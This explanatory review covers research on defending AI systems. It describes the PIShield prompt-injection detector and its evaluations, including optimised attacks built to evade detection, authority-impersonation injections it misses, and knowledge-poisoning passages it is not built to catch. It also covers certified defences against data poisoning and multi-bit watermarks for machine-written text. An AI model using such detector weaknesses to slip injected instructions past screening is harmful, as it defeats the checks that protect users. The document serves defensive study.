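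PIShield needs access to a model's internal state, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide, but Zou and colleagues say the detector can use a different model from the one it protects. A small open model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, can screen the data before they reach GPT-4. PIShield's results with the even smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct support this, with at most 5% false positives and 4% false negatives on any dataset. The approach is plausible because PIShield checks what the data contain, not how the protected model will react. A small model might still miss an instruction that only a stronger model can understand.

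The researchers also simulated an attacker with full access to the detector and both models. The attacker optimised injected text to avoid detection while controlling the output. PIShield missed 2% of these attacks on one dataset and none on the other three. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two aims conflict, since text that controls a model more effectively also looks more like an instruction. But they used only one optimisation method, with 100 steps and short inputs, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

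### Later tests

PIShield did worse in later tests on LongPIBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues that uses long documents and an attack that poses as a message from someone in authority. It raised no false alarms but missed 34% of attacks on paper reviews, 45% on CVs, 85% on emails and 13% on code reviews. In the original tests on long documents it had missed at most 2%, although the malicious instruction appeared three times in each of those documents. PIShield and LongPIBench share authors, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against PIShield. The other detectors had serious problems too, and only PIShield caught attacks in all four tasks without a false alarm.

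In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the company Operant AI independently compared five methods that use a model's internal signals. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 clean inputs with each of two recent open models, Gemma and Qwen. They measured the chance that a method scores a random attack higher than a random clean input, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. PIShield scored 0.935 on Gemma, the best of the five, but 0.793 on Qwen, about the same as Attention Tracker.

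PIShield was weakest on the attacks that worked. On Qwen, it scored 0.898 on attacks that failed and 0.637 on those that succeeded. The gap was smaller on Gemma, where it scored 0.980 and 0.821. Attention Tracker showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.949 on successful attacks against Qwen. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield responds to the presence of an injection, while attention is closer to what shapes the reply. Operators care most about successful attacks, so the overall scores understate this weakness.

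However, Gupta and Tembey gave PIShield the user's task together with the data, whereas the original design takes only the data as input. Every input in their test therefore contained a legitimate instruction, which may have made the injected one harder to detect.

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, also found the released detector poorly calibrated for a newer kind of injection, which they attribute to a lack of such examples in its training data. Zou and colleagues themselves acknowledge that PIShield depends on the variety of its training examples. They also warn that it may flag harmless instructions in the data it checks. PIShield is not given the user's task, so it cannot check whether an instruction is part of that task.

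### Commands and false statements

In two of its original tests, PIShield caught nearly every injected text that ordered the model to give a wrong answer to the user's question. PoisonedRAG can produce the same wrong answer with a passage that simply states it. Such a passage resembles the Wikipedia texts that PIShield learned to treat as clean, so the detector isn't built to find it.

This is an inference, because none of the tests above ran PIShield on PoisonedRAG. PIShield might detect some of the false texts by accident, since each one in the black-box version begins with the targeted question, which a model may treat as a request.

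The AttnTrace paper indirectly supports the inference. In it, Wang and colleagues judge that PromptLocate, a tool for locating injected instructions, would be ineffective against knowledge corruption because of its design. The same reasoning applies to PIShield.

TracLLM and AttnTrace can handle both injected instructions and false statements because they measure a text's influence on the output. They still need someone to report the bad output first. PIShield could give that warning for an injected instruction, but a warning about a false statement would probably have to come from a user who knows it is false or from a separate fact-checking system.

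## Papers on provable guarantees, watermarks and speech recognition

The other four papers on Zou's homepage date from 2022 to 2024. The first tests how well speech recognition models work under random noise. The three later papers give mathematical guarantees against deliberate attacks on classifiers that learn from a few examples, models that take several kinds of input, and watermarks in machine-written text. Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

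### Speech recognition under noise

In *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022), Rajendran and Zou tested three speech-to-text models: wav2vec2, HuBERT and DistilHuBERT. The two researchers contributed equally and wrote the paper at the University of Chicago.

They disturbed the recordings by adding white noise at random points, speeding the speech up or slowing it down, and deleting short chunks. They then measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words a model gets wrong. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recordings, HuBERT handled the disturbances better than wav2vec2 but was about 25% slower. DistilHuBERT also did better than wav2vec2 on a second collection, TIMIT. The LibriSpeech test compared the "large" version of HuBERT with the "base" version of wav2vec2, so model size may explain part of the difference.

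Rajendran and Zou also added noise to the output of wav2vec2's layers, one layer at a time. Errors rose most when they disturbed layers 6 to 8, and they concluded that these layers hold higher-level information such as context and meaning. The evidence for this is weak, because they predicted in their introduction that such layers should be more robust to noise. When they scaled the noise to the size of each layer's signals, almost every layer was robust. Only layer 11 was highly sensitive, and they could not explain why.

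They left adversarial noise, which an attacker designs to cause errors, for future work. Tests with random noise are weak evidence of the effects of adversarial noise, because an attacker would look for the most damaging change.

### Certified robustness

The evidence that most defences work, including PIShield, comes from experiments. An experiment shows only that a defence withstood the attacks its designers tried, and stronger attacks have broken many such defences. Certified robustness means proving that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters no more than a stated amount of the input.

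The usual measure is certified accuracy. For each test input $x$, the defender calculates $T^*(x)$, the largest number of alterations that the proof covers. Certified accuracy at $T$ alterations is the share of the $N$ test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the proof covers at least $T$:

$$\mathrm{CA}(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbb{I}\big(\hat{y}(x)=y(x)\big)\,\mathbb{I}\big(T^*(x)\ge T\big)$$

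Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted label and $y(x)$ is the true label. The first condition is needed because a wrong prediction can be as stable as a correct one. No attack within the limit can push accuracy below this figure. Accuracy under one simulated attack is less informative, because a better attack might lower it further.

### FCert: learning from a few examples

In few-shot classification, a user collects a few labelled examples of each class, such as five pictures of dogs and five of cats. A foundation model, a large general-purpose model, turns each picture into a vector, and the classifier labels a new picture by comparing its vector with those of the examples. An attacker could tamper with some of the examples, perhaps by posting altered pictures online for the user to download, and the changes can be too small to see.

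Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, presented what they call the first certified defence against this attack. Zou is the second of the three authors. For each class $c$, FCert sorts the distances $d_1^c\le\dots\le d_K^c$ between the new picture and the $K$ examples. It discards the $K'$ smallest and the $K'$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$R^c=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'}d_i^c$$

FCert chooses the class with the smallest average distance. In the example below, which uses invented distances, the new picture shows a dog and FCert discards the smallest and largest distances.

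| Class | Distances to the five examples | Average after discarding | Worst case with one poisoned example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cat | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 7 |

The attacker does the most damage to the dog class by replacing the nearest example with a very distant one. If the new distance were 1,000, an ordinary average would jump from 4 to about 204 and the answer would become "cat". FCert discards the 1,000 and the 3, then averages 4, 5 and 6. The result cannot exceed 5, however distant the poisoned picture is. In the cat class, the attacker can lower the average only from 8 to 7. Since 5 is still less than 7, the answer stays "dog" even if the attacker poisons one example in each class.

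Two poisoned dog pictures would defeat this version, because FCert would discard only one of their extreme distances. By default, Wang and colleagues discarded two distances at each end, which leaves the median of the five. The guarantee can then cover up to two poisoned examples per class, but only when the classes are far enough apart. Wang and colleagues also proved that the calculated limit is the best possible for this method, because some attack with one more poisoned example changes the answer or produces a tie.

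The paper's graphs show that FCert had higher certified accuracy than three earlier certified defences on three image collections, with foundation models from OpenAI and Meta. FCert's certified accuracy was also higher than the accuracy of two ordinary few-shot methods under a single simulated attack. FCert was as fast as those methods and, without an attack, about as accurate. The standard setting used only 100 test pictures per collection, so small differences mean little.

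Wang and colleagues give exact accuracy figures for one simulated attack, although these aren't guarantees. The test used 15 bird species with 15 examples of each, and FCert discarded the five smallest and five largest distances. Accuracy was 98% without poisoning, 94% with four poisoned examples per species, 54% with six and zero with eight. The guarantee could cover at most five poisoned examples per species in this setting, and accuracy fell steeply beyond that.

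The guarantee applies only if the foundation model is sound and the attacker doesn't alter the picture being classified. It therefore doesn't cover backdoor attacks, which alter both that picture and the examples. The conference's reviewers doubted that poisoning is a realistic threat in many few-shot settings. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may have no chance to poison the examples if the user takes a few from a trusted source.

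### MMCert: combining images and sound

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) protects multi-modal models, which combine several kinds of input, against attacks on the input itself. Zou is third of its four authors. One test model classified a speaker's emotion from video and sound, and the other marked the road surface using a colour image and a depth image.

MMCert gives the model a small random part of each input, records its answer, and repeats this 100 times. It then returns the most common answer. In the emotion test, each sample contained 5 of the 108 video frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio frames.

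An attacker who alters a few frames can influence only the samples that contain them. Let $q$ be the chance that a sample contains no altered frame. If $n_i$ is the number of elements in input $i$, $k_i$ the number sampled and $r_i$ the number altered, then

$$q=\prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

At worst, the attacker takes a share $1-q$ of the votes from the leading answer and gives the same share to the runner-up. Apart from small rounding terms, the leader is safe if

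$$p_A-p_B\ge 2(1-q)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the leader and the runner-up. If the attacker alters eight video frames and eight audio frames, $q$ is about 61%, so the leader needs to be ahead by 78 percentage points. MMCert estimates the shares from the 100 votes and allows for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

At that level of attack, Wang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for more than 40% of the test recordings. The earlier method, randomized ablation, could guarantee none. It was designed for a single input, so Wang and colleagues adapted it by pooling the video and audio frames and sampling 3,000 of them. An average sample held about four video frames but three times as much audio as MMCert's. About 46% of the samples contained an altered frame, compared with 39% for MMCert, and the required lead rose to 92 points. Even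 a unanimous result from a hundred votes cannot establish a lead that large with enough confidence.

MMCert reached the same limit when the attacker altered ten frames of each kind, and its certified accuracy fell to zero. More votes could probably extend the guarantee, but each vote requires another run of the model. The method also requires training the model on heavily thinned inputs, because an ordinary model does badly on them.

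The guarantee covers any change to a limited number of elements. Eight frames are 7% of the video but only 0.01% of the audio. The guarantee would not apply if an attacker added faint noise to the whole soundtrack, because that would alter every audio frame. Wang and colleagues left such attacks for future research.

### A watermark that identifies the user

Wenjie Qu of the National University of Singapore led the remaining paper, *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Zou is the seventh of its nine authors. The final version appeared in the proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025 (pages 201–220).

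A simple watermark shows only that a machine wrote a text. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a user's account number, so the company running the model can trace a fake news story or a phishing email to the account that produced it.

The method builds on an earlier watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to select half of the vocabulary as a "green list", then raises the scores of those tokens. Watermarked text therefore contains more green tokens than the 50% expected by chance.

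To add a 20-bit message, Qu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They divide the message into four segments of five bits, each with 32 possible values.
2. A Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code common in data storage, expands the four segments into six. The original message can be recovered even if any one of the six is wrong.
3. The previous token determines which segment the next token will carry. The value of that segment then helps to select the green list.

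To read the message, the software tries all 32 values for each segment and keeps the one that gives the most green tokens. The right value makes most of the segment's tokens green, compared with about half for a wrong value. This takes 192 trials, whereas trying every 20-bit message would take about a million. Because common words could give some segments far more tokens than others ("the" alone makes up 3.4% of ordinary text), the researchers assign words to segments according to their frequency.

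The table shows how often each method recovered the whole message from a 200-token text, and the time per text. The exhaustive search is by Fernandez and colleagues. Yoo and colleagues assign one to three bits to each token.

| Method | 20 bits | Time | 32 bits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 99.2% | 5 s | Not run | About 8 hours (estimate) |
| Short pieces per token | 49.2% | 0.01 s | 8.4% | 0.01 s |
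| Qu and colleagues | 97.6% | 0.1 s | 94.0% | 0.6 s |

The method is slightly less accurate than exhaustive search but fast enough for long messages. These results are for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. In a study, 25 participants gave watermarked and ordinary texts almost the same quality scores.

Inserting, deleting or replacing one token in the finished text changes at most two pairs of neighbouring tokens, so a given number of edits can affect only a limited number of green tokens. Qu and colleagues use this limit in their proof to calculate the chance that more segments will be wrong than the code can repair. For a 20-bit message in 200 tokens, the texts could withstand 17 edits on average with at most a 0.1% chance of losing the message.

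The proof assumes that the attacker does not know the secret key. A thorough paraphrase can easily exceed 17 edits, so the evidence for robustness to paraphrasing is experimental. The method recovered the message from 80% of paraphrased texts, and the error-correcting code accounted for 18 percentage points of that. Qu and colleagues did not test texts rewritten by hand, because they assumed that an attacker who uses a language model wants to save effort.

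The proof also does not guarantee that the method will recognise a text without a watermark. This is the main weakness later work has found. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* and report that it wrongly detected a watermark in more than 90% of unwatermarked texts. They attribute these errors to the decoder turning any text into the nearest valid message. If most account numbers were in use, a company could wrongly attribute a human author's text to one of its customers.

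The 90% figure probably depends on the decoder's settings. With the six-segment code above, only about 18% of random segment sequences are close enough to a valid message to be repaired. A decoder that rejected the rest would raise fewer false alarms, but an 18% rate would still be far too high to justify accusing anyone. When Kim and colleagues added rejection thresholds to earlier methods of this kind, detection fell towards random guessing.

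Their alternative, BREW, repeats the message in separate blocks of text. It estimates the message by a vote among the blocks, then checks whether enough of them match what that message should produce. After the researchers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, BREW detected 96.5% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 2% of unwatermarked texts. In exchange, it can carry less information.

Other researchers have improved on different aspects of the watermark. *PURA*, a method from August 2026, hides the message in the random choices a model makes when it picks words. It aims to leave the model's word probabilities unchanged on average, whereas Qu and colleagues deliberately shift them.

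In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) call the method by Qu and colleagues the state of the art, but report that their own method recovers 16 to 24 bits from 200 tokens near-perfectly. They convert each account number into a much longer code and find the closest match in a secret table. The table takes 256 MB for 24-bit numbers but would need 64 GB for 32-bit numbers, which Qu and colleagues could already handle in under a second.
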